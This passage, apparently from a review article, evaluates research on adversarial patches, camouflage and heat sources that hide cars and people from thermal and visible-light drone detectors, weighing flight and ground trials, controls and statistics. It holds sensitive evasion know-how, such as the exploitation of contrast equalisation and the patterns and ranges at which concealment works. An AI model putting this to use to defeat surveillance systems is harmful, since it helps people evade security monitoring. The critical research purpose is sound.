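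Zhu, Ming and colleagues measured how much each part of their attack contributed to hiding cars from COMO on DroneVehicle. A patch with predicted infrared colours reached 53.1%. Making it look natural reduced this to 44.2%, since the optimiser had fewer colours and textures to choose from. Shifting the car added 16 points, bringing the figure to 60.2%, and a loss function that balances attack strength against camouflage raised it to 64.2%.

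### Could the displacement happen in a real scene?

A patch on a car's roof can't move the whole car in the infrared image. The introduction to CamoShift suggests that a patch could shift an object's location in one band, but in the experiments software shifts the object. Zhu, Ming and colleagues justify this shift as a model of timing differences between the two cameras, which may have different exposure times, frame rates or readout, so a moving car can appear at a different position in each image.

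*Mitigating the Impact of Prominent Position Shift in Drone-based RGBT Object Detection* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes the same effect in real drone images, where a shift of five pixels can separate a person's box from the person. It also reports that real shifts differ in direction and distance even within one image pair, so CamoShift's separate offset for each object is more realistic than moving the whole image would be.

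CamoShift's largest offsets are harder to justify. It limits the shift along each axis to 12, 24 or 48 pixels, depending on the object's size. At the XT2's ground sampling distance from a height of 100 m, these limits correspond to 0.8, 1.6 and 3.3 m. A car at 50 km/h covers those distances in about 60, 120 and 235 milliseconds. A 60-millisecond delay between two unsynchronised cameras is plausible, but 235 milliseconds is longer than the interval between frames in HIT-UAV.

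Measurements on DroneVehicle support this. Yuan and colleagues found that more than 20% of boxes differed between the bands, using cut-offs of 3 pixels in position or size and 3 degrees in angle. They attribute this to careless labelling as well as timing. *Cross-modal Offset-guided Dynamic Alignment and Fusion for Weakly Aligned UAV Object Detection* (2025) reports a share of about 35%, with most deviations between 0 and 15 pixels. Only the smallest of CamoShift's three limits lies within that range.

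The direction of a shift matters as much as its distance. A timing difference between the paired images displaces a moving car along its path, and cars in the same lane should all shift the same way. A parked car would shift only if the drone moved, and the road would then shift with it. CamoShift can shift a car, even a parked one, in whichever direction harms the detector most.

An outsider would have little control over the offset between the visible and infrared images. A driver can choose a speed but not the delay between the cameras. To set a particular offset, an attacker would have to alter the infrared stream or disrupt the cameras' synchronisation, which requires much the same access as the whole-image attacks.

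CamoShift is more useful as a test of how well a detector tolerates misalignment, but that test would need controls. Cutting out the car and pasting it back in the same place would show whether the editing itself affects the detector. A second control would shift the car by the same distance without a patch, either in a random direction or along its direction of travel. If random shifts hid almost as many cars as CamoShift does, the detector would have a fault that ordinary traffic could trigger.

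Some fusion detectors don't assume that the images line up. *Bridging Severe Cross-Modal Misalignment* (2026) presents a detector that first aligns the two images, along with a benchmark that rotates, stretches and moves DroneVehicle's infrared images by tens to hundreds of pixels. Those changes affect the whole frame, so a single correction could undo them, but it couldn't put one car back in place without also moving the road around it. Detectors that keep a separate output for each band should work better against CamoShift, since each image still contains a complete car.

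### What pasted patches leave out

DroneVehicle contains day and night images, and Long and colleagues pasted the patch onto every vehicle in each image. They do not mention leaving out the night images, in which sunlight could not have warmed the patch's colours. Some of CDUPatch's reported success may therefore come from heat patterns that could not exist at night. Separate success rates for day and night images would show how much.

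Heat flow within the patch is probably a smaller problem. In a thin insulating board, heat would spread sideways by only a few millimetres, far less than the width a pixel covers from 100 m. Airflow over a moving car matters more for colour patterns, but a pasted patch looks the same whether the car is parked or moving.

CDUPatch's network also leaves out the camera's frame-by-frame conversion to 8 bits, because it predicts one fixed grey level for each colour. Zhu, Ming and colleagues acknowledge that their own network learns a mapping from example images and does not reproduce how a thermal camera forms an image.

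Pasted patches may also be sharper than anything around them. Video compression discards fine, faint detail, so a drone that sends compressed video to a ground station would lose some of the patch. An evaluator can allow for both by pasting the patch first, then blurring the image and compressing it at the settings of the actual video link.

In their formula, Long and colleagues use the same mask to place the patch in both bands, so misaligned image pairs could also have inflated their success rate. The effect is probably small, since random patches on the same images hid at most 11.2% of the cars.

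Experiments on the ground give some idea of how much simulations overstate attack success by leaving out physical effects. Zhu, Zeng and colleagues simulated clothing on three-dimensional models of people, which is more realistic than pasting a flat patch. Their average ASR was 99.6% in simulation and 71.0% with real clothing. The drop for a car seen from a drone could be larger or smaller, but there is no good reason to expect no drop.

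Finally, all these simulations score separate images, while a surveillance system usually follows objects through video. Dela Cruz, Santos and Navarro (2026), in *Physical Adversarial Attacks on AI Surveillance Systems*, warn that hiding a target in one frame may have little practical effect if the system recovers its identity later. An ASR of 70% could mean that the same 70% of cars are hidden in every frame, so the operator never sees them, or that every car is hidden in 70% of frames, so each one appears sooner or later. To tell these cases apart, an evaluator would have to paste the patch onto the same car throughout a video and run the tracker as well as the detector.

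## Flight trials with physical patches

To find out how much of a digitally pasted patch's effect remains outdoors, researchers have to put a real patch on a real car and film it from above. Most who have done this used colour cameras, so their trials can't test anything that depends on heat, but a thermal patch faces the same difficulties with height, viewing angle, placement and movement.

### The first aerial patches

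*Adversarial Patch Camouflage against Aerial Detection* (2020) proposed patches as an alternative to camouflage nets, which are difficult to use quickly on something as large as an aircraft. A patch targets only the detector and, unlike a net, does not hide the aircraft from people. The study added its patches to stored aerial images and did not make physical ones.

*The Weaknesses of Adversarial Camouflage in Overhead Imagery* (2022) reports that pasted patches greatly reduced a detector's performance on VisDrone's colour images. But a network trained to look for patches could find earlier patch designs almost perfectly, so a patch may hide a car from the detector and still reveal that something is there.

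*Benchmarking Adversarial Patch Against Aerial Detection* (Lian, Mei and colleagues, 2022) optimised patches to lie on or beside aircraft. In digital tests, these lowered average precision by up to 87.86% in white-box attacks and 85.48% in black-box attacks. The physical tests used scaled-down scenes. A model at one hundredth of full size, filmed from 1 m, covers as many pixels as a real aircraft filmed from 100 m, but there is almost no air between it and the camera. Scale models would be an even poorer test of a thermal patch. How far heat spreads sideways depends on the sheet's material and thickness, so heat would blur a miniature pattern far more than a full-size one.

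### One car park and one side street

Du, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Physical Adversarial Attacks on an Aerial Imagery Object Detector*, filmed printed patches on real cars at two locations. They recorded the Side Street scene from the tenth floor of a building, 40 m up, and the Car Park scene from a drone at a fixed height of 60 m. They attacked a YOLOv3 detector they had trained on overhead images of cars.

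The team optimised each patch with full access to the detector, using images taken earlier at the same place. One design was a panel for the car's roof. The other was three strips on the ground around the car, so a driver could park inside the pattern without altering the vehicle.

To measure the effect, Du and colleagues used objectness, which is YOLOv3's confidence that a box contains any object at all:

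objectness score ratio = average score with the patch / average score without it

A ratio of 0.25 means the score fell by 75%. In the digital tests, they could compare the same car in the same image before and after pasting the patch, so they averaged each car's percentage fall instead. The table gives both kinds of result as percentage falls.

| Patch and place | Camera | Digital, random pattern | Digital, optimised | Real cars, optimised |
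|---|---|---|---|---|
| Roof, Side Street | Building, 40 m | 29% | 71% | 66% to 80% (six measurements) |
| Strips around car, Side Street | Building, 40 m | 22% | 81% | 25% and 57% |
| Roof, Car Park | Drone, 60 m | 51% | 88% | 25%, 49% and 79% |

The roof patch filmed from the building worked about as well on real cars as in the digital test. From the drone, the average fall was 51%, compared with 88% in the digital test. Random patterns produced the same 51% fall in the digital test of that car park, so the real optimised patches did no better on average than random ones pasted in digitally. Du and colleagues did not film random patches on real cars, so it is unclear from the flight how much of the effect came from the optimised pattern.

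A lower score doesn't necessarily hide a car. A car that normally scores 0.9 would average 0.67 with the white car's fall, the smallest of the three. At a threshold of 0.5, the operator would usually still see its box. The same car would average 0.46 with the grey car's fall and 0.19 with the blue car's. The blue car stood in shade and the other two in sunlight, so the trial can't separate the effect of colour from that of light.

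The recordings are also short. The drone footage of patched cars has 1,084 frames, which last 43 seconds at 25 frames a second. They show the same three cars in one car park, so the effective sample size is closer to three than to a thousand.

### The 2026 study of digital-to-physical transfer

Woo and Lee (2026), in *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection*, studied the same scenes with the same type of detector, trained on the same collection of overhead images. They compared a patch on the roof, three strips around the car and two strips beside it. The table gives their digital results for Side Street, in percent. Without a patch, the detector's mAP was 56.2%. "Score fall" is the average fall in objectness, and "with weather" means that the optimisation also included simulated rain, snow, fog and changes of light.

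| Layout | mAP, random | mAP, optimised | mAP, with weather | Score fall, random | Score fall, optimised | Score fall, with weather |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| On the roof | 20.0 | 6.0 | 4.1 | 29.1 | 72.6 | 53.8 |
| Around the car | 27.3 | 7.5 | 4.9 | 20.7 | 85.5 | 79.4 |
| Beside the car | 39.7 | 10.9 | 5.5 | 15.7 | 67.4 | 66.5 |

Woo and Lee conclude that strips around the car are the strongest digital layout and that simulated weather does not help the optimisation. Both conclusions depend on measuring the attacks by the fall in score. Measured by mAP, the roof patch is the strongest, and all three layouts do more damage when optimised with simulated weather. The same was true when Woo and Lee added simulated weather to the test images.

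They also attribute the damage mainly to the optimised patterns rather than to covering or placement. The result for the strips beside the car is consistent with this, since random patterns accounted for only 17 of the 45 mAP points lost. The roof panel result is not, because a random pattern alone lowered mAP by 36 points and optimisation lowered it by only another 14.

Random patterns may not be a sufficient control. In another of their experiments, strongly penalising abrupt colour changes made the strips around the car almost uniform, but the strips still lowered the score by 47%, more than twice as much as random strips. The average colour may therefore explain a good part of the effect.

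Woo and Lee's paper contains no new physical results. They describe the filming as part of their evaluation, but their results table cites Du and colleagues. All 11 ratios and the total frame counts match those from the 2021 trial. The two papers should count as one physical trial, and the layout with strips only beside the car has no physical result.

The older recordings by Du and colleagues support Woo and Lee's conclusion that roof patches transfer better to real scenes. Du and colleagues filmed both layouts under only one set of conditions, with parked cars in sunlight. There, the roof patch lowered the scores of the grey and white cars by 75% and 72%, while the strips lowered them by 57% and 25%. Woo and Lee suggest that small placement errors and changes in viewpoint disturb the alignment between strips and car, whereas a roof patch moves with the vehicle.

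They left Car Park out of their digital tests because patches on closely parked cars interfere with one another. This interference may have inflated the 88% in the earlier digital test, in which the software pasted a patch onto every detected car. Only three cars had patches at the real site, so this difference could explain part of the apparent loss between simulation and flight.

Strips would probably be harder to use against a thermal drone. Those in the trial were 20 cm wide, which is about three pixels in an XT2 image taken from 100 m. The camera would resolve the roof panel more easily from that height.

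### How success changes with height

Du and colleagues flew at one height, so their results can't show the height at which a patch becomes too small to work. The 2022 paper *Adversarial Patch Attack on Multi-Scale Object Detection for UAV Remote Sensing Images* used a small DJI Mini 2 drone at heights from 25 to 120 m. The table gives the attack success rates that appear to come from its physical test. The original table labels them as percentages, but the values run from 0.00 to 0.73 and are almost certainly fractions.

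| Height | YOLOv3 | YOLOv5 |
|---|---|---|
| 25–40 m | 45% | 44% |
| 45–60 m | 73% | 50% |
| 65–80 m | 60% | 50% |
| 85–100 m | 24% | 9% |
| 105–120 m | 12% | 0% |
| All heights | 43% | 30% |

These rates cover 8,740 patched objects for YOLOv3 and 7,540 for YOLOv5, although the same objects probably appear in many frames. Success fell sharply above about 85 m. Digital tests did not show this drop. At a threshold of 0.5, the pasted patch succeeded against the two detectors in 87% and 82% of cases between 105 and 120 m, and for one detector this was the highest success rate at any height.

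A likely reason for the gap is that software can shrink a pasted patch to the right size while keeping its details sharper than a distant camera would. The physical test may also have used a different threshold, so the exact size of the gap is uncertain, but a modest change of threshold would not easily explain a difference of more than 70 points.

*EVD4UAV* (2024) built a set of drone images for testing patches at different altitudes and used it to evaluate three other attacks, one white-box and two black-box, on three detectors. None of these attacks remained reliably effective as altitude changed either.

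Flights are expensive, and Du and colleagues mention aviation approval and staff among the obstacles to testing more conditions. Some later researchers have used computer graphics instead. *Digital-to-Physical Visual Consistency Optimization for Adversarial Patch Generation in Remote Sensing Scenes* (2024) rendered three-dimensional scenes to control the surroundings. *Texture- and Shape-based Adversarial Attacks* (2024) criticises traditional attacks for often neglecting the limits of physical implementation. The defence study *ARMOR* (2026) keeps the roof-patch scenario but mainly uses a stationary aerial camera, which avoids the changes in height that a patch has to work across when viewed from a drone.

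### Camouflage over a whole vehicle

A pattern covering the entire vehicle gives the camera more area to resolve and remains partly visible from every side. *Fully Covered Adversarial Camouflage Against Remote Sensing Detection* (2025) describes such a pattern for hiding objects from drones. Its optimiser uses a renderer that simulates lighting, surface reflection and scattering in the air. The optimiser trains the camouflage at several distances and is designed to keep its effect consistent between frames.

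The study reports a "temporal attack success rate" of 84.5%. Its abstract doesn't define the rate or specify whether it comes from digital or physical tests, though the project included both. If 84.5% is an average over frames rather than the share of clips in which the vehicle is never detected, the vehicle could still be detected in about one frame in six, often enough for many trackers to follow it.

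Compared with earlier methods, the camouflage lowered average precision by a further 18.4% on average across several black-box detectors and raised the attack success rate by 70.4%. These figures may be relative changes or percentage points. A fair control would be the same vehicle in ordinary paint of similar average colour, since repainting a car can by itself make it unfamiliar to a detector. The renderer models reflected light, so the results don't show whether the camouflage would work in thermal images, which mainly record emitted heat.

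### Infrared patches in flight

Long and colleagues flight-tested CDUPatch, a patch whose printed colours warm unequally in sunlight. They placed panels on car roofs and filmed them with the visible and infrared cameras on two DJI drones, the Matrice 30T and Matrice 4T. They describe the flights as black-box tests. In the published examples, the patched car goes undetected from several directions, against different backgrounds and at distances of 10 to 80 m.

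They also estimated a working range for three patches optimised on YOLOv3, YOLOv5 and YOLOv8. The paper's overall figure is 10 to 100 m, but only one patch covered that whole range. The others worked from 10 to 90 m and from 20 to 90 m. All three worked from every direction around the car.

Two patches worked at a "pose angle" of up to 50 degrees, and the third at up to 60 degrees. Long and colleagues first define this angle as the car's heading relative to the camera, which would conflict with the claim that direction doesn't matter. Later they call it the angle between the patch and the camera, which makes more sense. If 0 degrees means that the camera faces the panel squarely, then at 50 degrees a camera viewing a panel on a flat roof points 40 degrees below the horizon, and the panel appears to have 64% of its full area.

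The main text supports these limits with ranges and example images, but no success rates or trial counts. It doesn't specify how often a car had to disappear for a distance to count as working, so at 100 m the patch might have hidden the car in nearly every frame or in only half of them. It also doesn't give separate ranges for the visible and infrared cameras, although the two may resolve the panel differently.

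A comparison of the optimised patch with plain coloured panels may report results from the flights, since its caption says "in the real world". It gives the patch success rates of 71.5% in visible light and 75.6% in infrared. But both numbers also appear in the digital results for YOLOv5 on MSDrone, where 71.5% is the average over the two bands and 75.6% is the rate at a threshold of 0.7, so the caption may be wrong. Without trial counts, these percentages are weak evidence about real cars.

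Examples can show that an attack sometimes works, but measuring how often it works requires repeated passes. Even if a patch hid a car on all ten of ten independent passes, the true success rate could be as low as about 74% at the usual 95% confidence level. Several hundred frames from one pass would not narrow that range much.

### How the range compares with HIT-UAV

Long and colleagues give the distance between camera and car, whereas HIT-UAV records the drone's altitude, which ranges from 60 to 130 m. The two ranges seem to overlap well, but distance and altitude are equal only when the camera points straight down. With the camera 30 degrees below the horizon, a car in the centre of the image is 120 m away when the drone is at 60 m, and 260 m away when it is at 130 m.

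HIT-UAV's file names allow 56 combinations of altitude and camera angle. The centre of the image is within 100 m of the camera in only 19 of them, and within 90 m in only 13. All the combinations above 100 m altitude are outside the reported range. The flights therefore provide evidence for the lower and steeper views in HIT-UAV, but not for most of the 56 combinations.

Distance is also an imperfect measure of difficulty, because the number of pixels the panel fills depends on the lens as well. Through the XT2's 25 mm lens, a 1.2 m panel is about 29 pixels wide from 60 m and 18 from 100 m. A thermal camera with a wider field of view would record fewer pixels at the same distance. If resolution sets the limit, the patch might work from farther away on the XT2 than on the cameras Long and colleagues used if theirs had a wider view, but only from closer if theirs had a narrower one.

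In the visible-light flights with the DJI Mini 2, success had already fallen to 24% and 9% between 85 and 100 m, which is another reason to test the upper end of the range carefully. CDUPatch appeared to work farther away, but this could be due to differences in patch size, camera and detector, or to a looser definition of success.

### Night, cloud and other untested predictions

Long and colleagues claim that the thermal pattern is visible in sunny or cloudy weather. They support this with photographs of several panels in which the recorded infrared pattern resembles the one their network predicted. The photographs are useful evidence that colour can create a thermal pattern outdoors, but they don't establish how the pattern's strength changes with the weather. That would require measurements of sunlight and panel temperature.

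The main text mentions no night flight and gives no success rate for overcast days. According to the radiation formulas, a colour pattern should lose all or most of its infrared contrast in these conditions. Huang and colleagues tested their emissivity patches only in simulation, so a comparison of clear and overcast nights also remains to be done.

An initial test of the sunlight prediction would need only one parked car. An evaluator could film an optimised panel and a plain one from the same height at intervals from afternoon until well after sunset. Recording the raw thermal values would show whether the pattern faded, and running the detector on the converted video would show whether automatic gain control kept the attack working for longer. Repeating the test at several heights could separate the effect of lost detail from the effect of lost heat contrast.

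### Evidence from drones in service

In these trials, researchers attacked detectors that they had trained or chosen themselves. The results show what can happen in a planned test, but not whether anyone has used an adversarial patch against a thermal drone in service. A report of such an incident would need evidence that someone had optimised the pattern to affect a detector and that the detector failed.

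Ordinary thermal concealment reduces or blocks the heat contrast that reaches the camera, so the object becomes hard for both the operator and the software to find. It requires no knowledge of a neural network. Contrast can also disappear without concealment, as in Burke and colleagues' morning flights.

An adversarial patch may stop a detector from drawing a box around a car that a person watching the video can easily see. Such a miss would justify an investigation but wouldn't prove an attack, because detectors also miss visible objects for ordinary reasons. Investigators would need the original video and the exact detector, including its confidence threshold. They could then make two altered copies of the images, one with the suspected pattern replaced by a plain area of the same average brightness and one with the pattern's parts shuffled. If the detector found the car in both, the arrangement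 of the pattern would be a more likely cause of the original miss than low thermal contrast.

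## Ground trials on people and on thermal cameras

Most physical evidence about infrared attacks comes from pedestrians filmed near ground level. In a typical trial, a volunteer wears or holds a pattern a few metres from a thermal camera, and researchers count how often a detector misses the volunteer. These trials include the heat flow, sensor noise and contrast adjustment that digitally pasted patches leave out. But a person seen from 100 m covers at most about a hundredth as many pixels as one 8 m away, so the success rates may not hold for drones.

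### From heat sources to shaped patches

*Fooling thermal infrared pedestrian detectors in real world using small bulbs* (2021) describes the earliest of these attacks, a handheld board of small bulbs. In a thermal image, each bulb appears as a bright spot that fades smoothly outwards. The optimiser can therefore model the board as a sum of these spots and search for the bulb positions that most disrupt the detector. According to Wang and colleagues, the real board lowered the detector's performance by 34.48%.

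The board needs power and has to face the camera. In 2022, the same group made clothing with insulating material arranged in a pattern resembling a QR code. The material holds back body heat, so the areas it covers look colder than the rest. The pattern repeats across the garment so that part of it faces the camera from any direction.

In *HOTCOLD Block*, Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022) used plain warm and cold blocks instead of detailed textures, and optimised only the blocks' size, shape and position. *Physical Adversarial Attacks For Camera-based Smart Systems* (2023) describes a related attack, AIP, that optimises the outline and location of a piece of insulation.

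Other teams have since tested these attacks in simulation, with much weaker results. Li, Wan and colleagues (2025), in *AdvDisplay*, found that a detector's average precision was 84.4% with the bulb pattern and 87.2% with a random pattern. The QR-like pattern lowered average precision to 64.1% in their test but only to 89.9% in a test by Chen and colleagues. Patch size, placement and detector differ between such tests, and teams have little reason to tune another team's attack carefully.

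### Four trials from 2025 and 2026

*Thermal Topology Collapse* presents a "universal physical patch attack" (UPPA), in which everyone wears cold patches in the same optimised layout. Earlier attacks usually fitted the pattern to one person, pose or scene. UPPA's optimiser searches for curved shapes using only the detector's confidence scores. Li and colleagues built AdvDisplay, a panel of tiles that electricity can heat or cool, so its pattern can change without new materials.

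Zhu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Physical Adversarial Examples for Person Detectors in Thermal Images*, used three-dimensional models of a body and a coat to design clothing. They covered the models with real thermal photographs and optimised the arrangement of insulating pieces for all viewing directions. The pieces sit inside the coat, which looks ordinary in visible light. In AdvDyn, Chen and colleagues used surfaces of different emissivity, first as fixed patches and then as a panel whose emissivity changes with voltage.

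The table compares the physical trials. For AdvDyn, it lists the fixed patches.

| Attack | Distance | Horizontal angle | Images or video | Physical control | Attack success rate (ASR) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UPPA | 4.8–8.4 m | Not stated | 232 images | None reported | 92.59% |
| AdvDisplay | 1–5 m | Up to 30° either way | Number not stated | Volunteer holding nothing | 96.1% at 2 m, about 42% at 5 m |
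| Clothing by Zhu and colleagues | 3, 5 and 7 m | Full turn | 6,000 images from 100 videos, 8 volunteers | Random pattern and ordinary clothes | 80.11% indoors, 76.85% outdoors |
| AdvDyn | 2–8 m | 0° and 45° either way | 24 sequences of 100 frames | People without a patch | 94.45% indoors, 82.42% in the field, 52.78% in the city |

These rates can't be ranked against each other because the tests used different confidence thresholds and detectors. Zhu and colleagues counted a person as detected only if the confidence was at least 0.7, while *Thermal Topology Collapse* used 0.5 and Chen and colleagues used 0.3. A higher threshold makes it easier to evade detection. The clothing was tested on YOLOv9, UPPA on YOLOv3 and the other two on YOLOv5.

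UPPA's published numbers aren't fully consistent. The ASR was 100% up to 6 m and fell to 85.29% at 8.4 m. The seven rates average about 95%, whether or not they are weighted by the number of images, so averaging doesn't explain the overall figure of 92.59%. The percentages at the four longest distances also fit totals of 31, 29, 31 and 34 cases, but the team lists 33, 37, 34 and 37 images. The paper defines the ASR as covering only people the detector finds without the attack. A photograph of someone wearing the patches has no unpatched version to check, and the paper doesn't explain how the team chose which images to count.

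### Why real patches did better than simulated ones

Patches on real cars had less effect when filmed from a drone than in digital tests, but three of the four attacks on people worked better in physical tests than in digital ones. In digital tests against the same detectors, using stored street images, the attack success rate was 62.42% for UPPA, 48.2% for AdvDisplay and 81.18% for AdvDyn.

The physical trials were probably easier than the tests on stored images, because a cooperative volunteer stood close to the camera, often in a simple scene, whereas the stored images show passers-by in varied streets. AdvDisplay achieved its 96.1% ASR with a person holding a panel 36 cm wide, 2 m from the camera. At 5 m, where each tile covers far fewer pixels, the ASR was less than half as high. Li and colleagues attribute the drop to their camera's low resolution of 160 by 120 pixels.

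The clothing is the exception, with a modest and believable drop in ASR from 86.38% in simulation to 80.11% indoors and 76.85% outdoors. Zhu and colleagues simulated distances of 2.5 to 5 m and filmed at 3 to 7 m, so their simulation was also closer to the trial than a collection of street photographs would have been.

### How much the pattern contributes

Zhu and colleagues also ran the best controls. The same volunteers wore an ordinary coat, a coat with randomly placed insulating pieces and the optimised coat. Indoors, the detector missed them in 7.12% of images with the ordinary coat, 26.53% with the random one and 80.11% with the optimised one. Outdoors, the rates were 8.38%, 23.03% and 76.85%. In both settings, optimising the arrangement raised the miss rate by about 54 percentage points over random placement of the same material.

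They also note that fully insulated clothing had only a small effect in their earlier work. A detector can apparently still recognise a person whose torso is uniformly cold, perhaps from the outline, head and legs. The arrangement matters at this range because the camera can resolve it.

The other trials can't distinguish the effect of the pattern from the effect of covering the body. A volunteer with empty hands is a poor control for AdvDisplay, because any panel held in front of the chest hides some of the body's heat. In Li and colleagues' simulation, a random display had an attack success rate of 29.6%, so the optimised pattern accounted for less than 19 points of AdvDisplay's 48.2%.

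The UPPA trials lacked two controls, the outer garment without patches and a plain cold area of the same size. Digital tests suggest that the exact layout may matter less than the headline implies. Picking the best of many random layouts gave an attack success rate of 55.41%, only seven points below the full search, and replacing cold shapes with warm ones still gave 51.59%. Chen and colleagues did test a plain black square in simulation, and an AdvDyn pattern of the same size beat it by 41 points.

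### Changes of scene, posture and detector

AdvDyn's fixed patch hid people in 94.45% of cases indoors but 52.78% in a city. Chen and colleagues suggest that a detector responds differently to foliage than to the straight edges of buildings, so they made a separate patch for each setting. The field patch hid people in 91.18% of cases in the field and 31.03% in the city, while the city patch hid them in 68.57% of cases in the field and 80.43% in the city.

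This difference was the reason for building a panel that can switch patterns. The abstract reports an ASR of up to 91.55% with switching, but no result in the tables matches it. With the real panel, the best rates were 82.35% in the field and 56.25% in the city, compared with 68.63% and 41.67% for the wrong pattern. These percentages would fit 51 images in the field and 48 in the city, in which case the right pattern hid only seven more people in each place. Neither difference would be statistically significant by itself, even if every image were an independent trial.

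Weather had less effect on the clothing. Its ASR was 78.08% in sunshine, 75.83% under cloud and 74.58% in fog, with 1,200 images for each. Zhu and colleagues warn that the pattern fades when the air is hotter than about 30 °C, because the insulating pieces approach body temperature. When standing people crossed their arms in front of the coat, the ASR fell from 81.06% to 60.79%. These comparisons use thousands of images of the same few volunteers, so they don't show how much success varies from person to person.

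Success also depends on which detectors the attacker optimises the coat on. The coat optimised on YOLOv9 had a success rate of 50.11% against YOLOv8 and 18.55% against DINO, a transformer-based detector. A second coat, optimised on three detectors together, raised these rates to 68.33% and 57.29%.

UPPA's digital tests are broader, covering nine detectors and five infrared datasets. The average ASR ranged from 52.59% on M3FD to 77.90% on MFNet, with individual results between 12.84% and 97.17%. But the team optimised a separate patch for each of the 45 combinations, so "universal" means that one patch works for many people, not many detectors. A YOLOv3 patch optimised on one FLIR dataset averaged 49% on the other four datasets. The same patch scored 60.20% against Faster R-CNN and 14.30% against the transformer-based DETR.

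### Heat that misleads the camera

A heat source can also disrupt detection by changing how the camera processes the whole frame, without any pattern on the person. The survey *Can Autonomous Vehicles Keep Their Cool?* (Aaryan and Zhou, October 2026) reports that mAP fell by roughly 50% for pedestrian detection and 45% for visible-infrared fusion. It also reports up to 100% missed pedestrians and 91% success at creating false obstacles in real-world tests. It doesn't specify whether the falls in mAP are relative or in percentage points, and the 100% figure is for the most successful condition.

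The figures come from *The Heat is On* (Bhupathiraju, Xie and colleagues, 2026), which tested three thermal cameras, including the FLIR Boson, and three detectors, and traced the failures to contrast equalisation, calibration and lensing. The University of Florida's announcement, *Thermal cameras used in drones and robots can be tricked by heat* (2026), lists drones among the affected systems and adds that heat sources already in the environment can trigger the faults without anyone breaking into the device.

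Many cameras use histogram equalisation with a cap on how many pixels count towards each raw value's share of the grey levels. The cap stops a large, even background from taking nearly all the grey levels and leaves a larger share for small objects. If most raw values reach the cap, the conversion becomes almost linear, and a hot object that spans many temperatures can take a large part of the grey scale.

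Suppose a scene spans 20 °C in steps of 0.1 °C, the cap is 20 pixels per step, and all 200 steps reach it. A person 10 °C warmer than the ground is 100 steps above it, half the range, or about 128 grey levels. A heat source then adds 300 hotter steps, each with at least 20 pixels. The person's contrast falls to 100 steps out of 500, or 51 grey levels. This takes as few as 6,000 pixels, less than 2% of a 640 by 512 frame. Without the cap, those pixels would receive less than 2% of the grey levels.

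Calibration can go wrong because flat-field correction treats any unevenness as sensor error. If recent heat has left a trace on the sensor, the camera could store the trace as an error and subtract it from later frames, leaving a mark that looks like an object. The "ghost" artefacts that Bhupathiraju and colleagues list as a third effect probably come from stray radiation reflected inside the lens.

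A drone's thermal camera uses the same kinds of processing, but height limits how much a source on the ground can affect equalisation. From 100 m, a source would have to cover about 28 square metres to fill 6,000 pixels of an XT2 image, and a fire 1 m wide would fill only about 200. In the example above, that fire could lower the person's contrast from 128 to about 121 grey levels at most. If the camera stretches the full range instead, even a tiny source can still reduce contrast, as in the earlier campfire example. An evaluator can check how the contrast setting changes the effect by recording raw and converted images of the same scene.

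### How many pixels remain from the air

The main digital tests of both UPPA and the clothing used a FLIR street dataset. Zhu and colleagues list its camera as a Tau 2 with a 13 mm lens. The XT2 has the same core but a 25 mm lens, which nearly halves the angle each pixel covers. The table compares the two cameras for a person 1.7 m tall and 0.5 m wide.

| View | Width × height | Pixels on the person |
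|---|---|---|
| Street camera, 5 m away | 76 × 260 | about 20,000 |
| Street camera, 8 m away | 48 × 163 | about 7,800 |
| Street camera, 11 m away | 35 × 120 | about 4,200 |
| Drone at 100 m, camera 50° below the horizon | 6 × 12 | about 70 |
| Drone at 100 m, camera straight down | 7 × 4 | about 30 |

The 11 m row corresponds to the smallest people in the UPPA and AdvDisplay studies, which excluded anyone less than 120 pixels tall. *Thermal Topology Collapse* says this cutoff was meant to avoid unstable results on very small targets. Nobody in an XT2 image taken from 100 m would be tall enough to include. With the camera angled 30 degrees below the horizon, the drone would have to descend to about 9 m for a person to reach 120 pixels.

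At that height the camera might still resolve the patterns, but at HIT-UAV's heights it would lose most of their detail. From 100 m at 50 degrees below the horizon, AdvDisplay's 81 tiles would together cover about 11 pixels. The insulating pieces in the clothing are narrower than a pixel. UPPA uses larger shapes, but its whole pattern, a quarter of the wearer's height across, would cover about 5 by 3 pixels.

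The ground trials already show this loss. The clothing's ASR stayed above 78% from 3 to 8 m and then fell quickly, which Zhu and colleagues attribute to the pattern's small size in the image. Chen and colleagues say the patterns' relative performance stayed the same in tests beyond 15 m, but give no success rates for those tests. HIT-UAV's lowest flights were at 60 m.

In the bulb study, the temperature a camera measured at one point on a bulb did not change with distance. This can hold only while that point fills at least one pixel. Heat sources that appear as separate spots at street level may merge into one faint glow from a drone.

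### The body from above

All four recent attacks place most or all of their pattern on the upper body, which a street-level detector relies on for much of its evidence, but a camera directly overhead sees almost none of a person's chest.

*Thermal Topology Collapse* examined which parts of the image YOLOv3 responds to. Without the attack, the response centres on the torso, and the patches weaken and spread it. People in HIT-UAV images are small bright shapes, so a detector trained on that dataset can't rely on the same evidence, and a patch optimised to interrupt a torso's outline would have nothing equivalent to interrupt.

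Chen and colleagues come closest to testing this. They claim that the patch still worked at overhead angles of 45 and 60 degrees, but they don't give separate rates for those views. Their software places the patch between a person's shoulders and hips. From directly above, these points nearly coincide, so there would be almost no room for the patch.

If a cold patch affects a detector from the air, it most likely does so by changing the person's average brightness. If a person is 10 °C warmer than the ground and a patch at ground temperature fills half of each pixel, the apparent difference falls to about 5 °C. This would be ordinary thermal concealment, since any pattern with the same average brightness would have the same effect. A patch colder than the ground could make the person stand out as a dark spot.

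### Motion and height

Ground trials mostly used a fixed camera, with volunteers who stood, sat or slowly turned. On a drone, the camera moves too, which adds microbolometer blur. If the pixels take 10 milliseconds to respond and the drone is at 100 m, flying forward at 5 m/s shifts the image by less than one pixel in that time. Panning the camera at 20 degrees per second shifts it by about five pixels, nearly the width of a person. Such a pan would blur away a pattern that is already close to the resolution limit, though the detector might also miss a person without a pattern.

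Lenhard and colleagues point out that export-restricted thermal cameras often record fewer than nine frames per second, while the saved video may run at 25. The extra frames are copies, so an evaluator who includes them all can count one real observation nearly three times, which makes a trial seem larger than it was. The volunteers' slow turns also don't show whether a detector would find the person again a moment later, after a change in heading or posture.

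Height also changes the background. A street camera films a person against buildings, trees or sky, whereas a drone films them against ground whose temperature changes through the day. Zhu and colleagues photographed clothes by day and night for their simulation, but they report their physical results by weather without separating day from night. The insulating pieces could show a different contrast in a night search in cold air than they did in the trials.

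### Which findings should carry over

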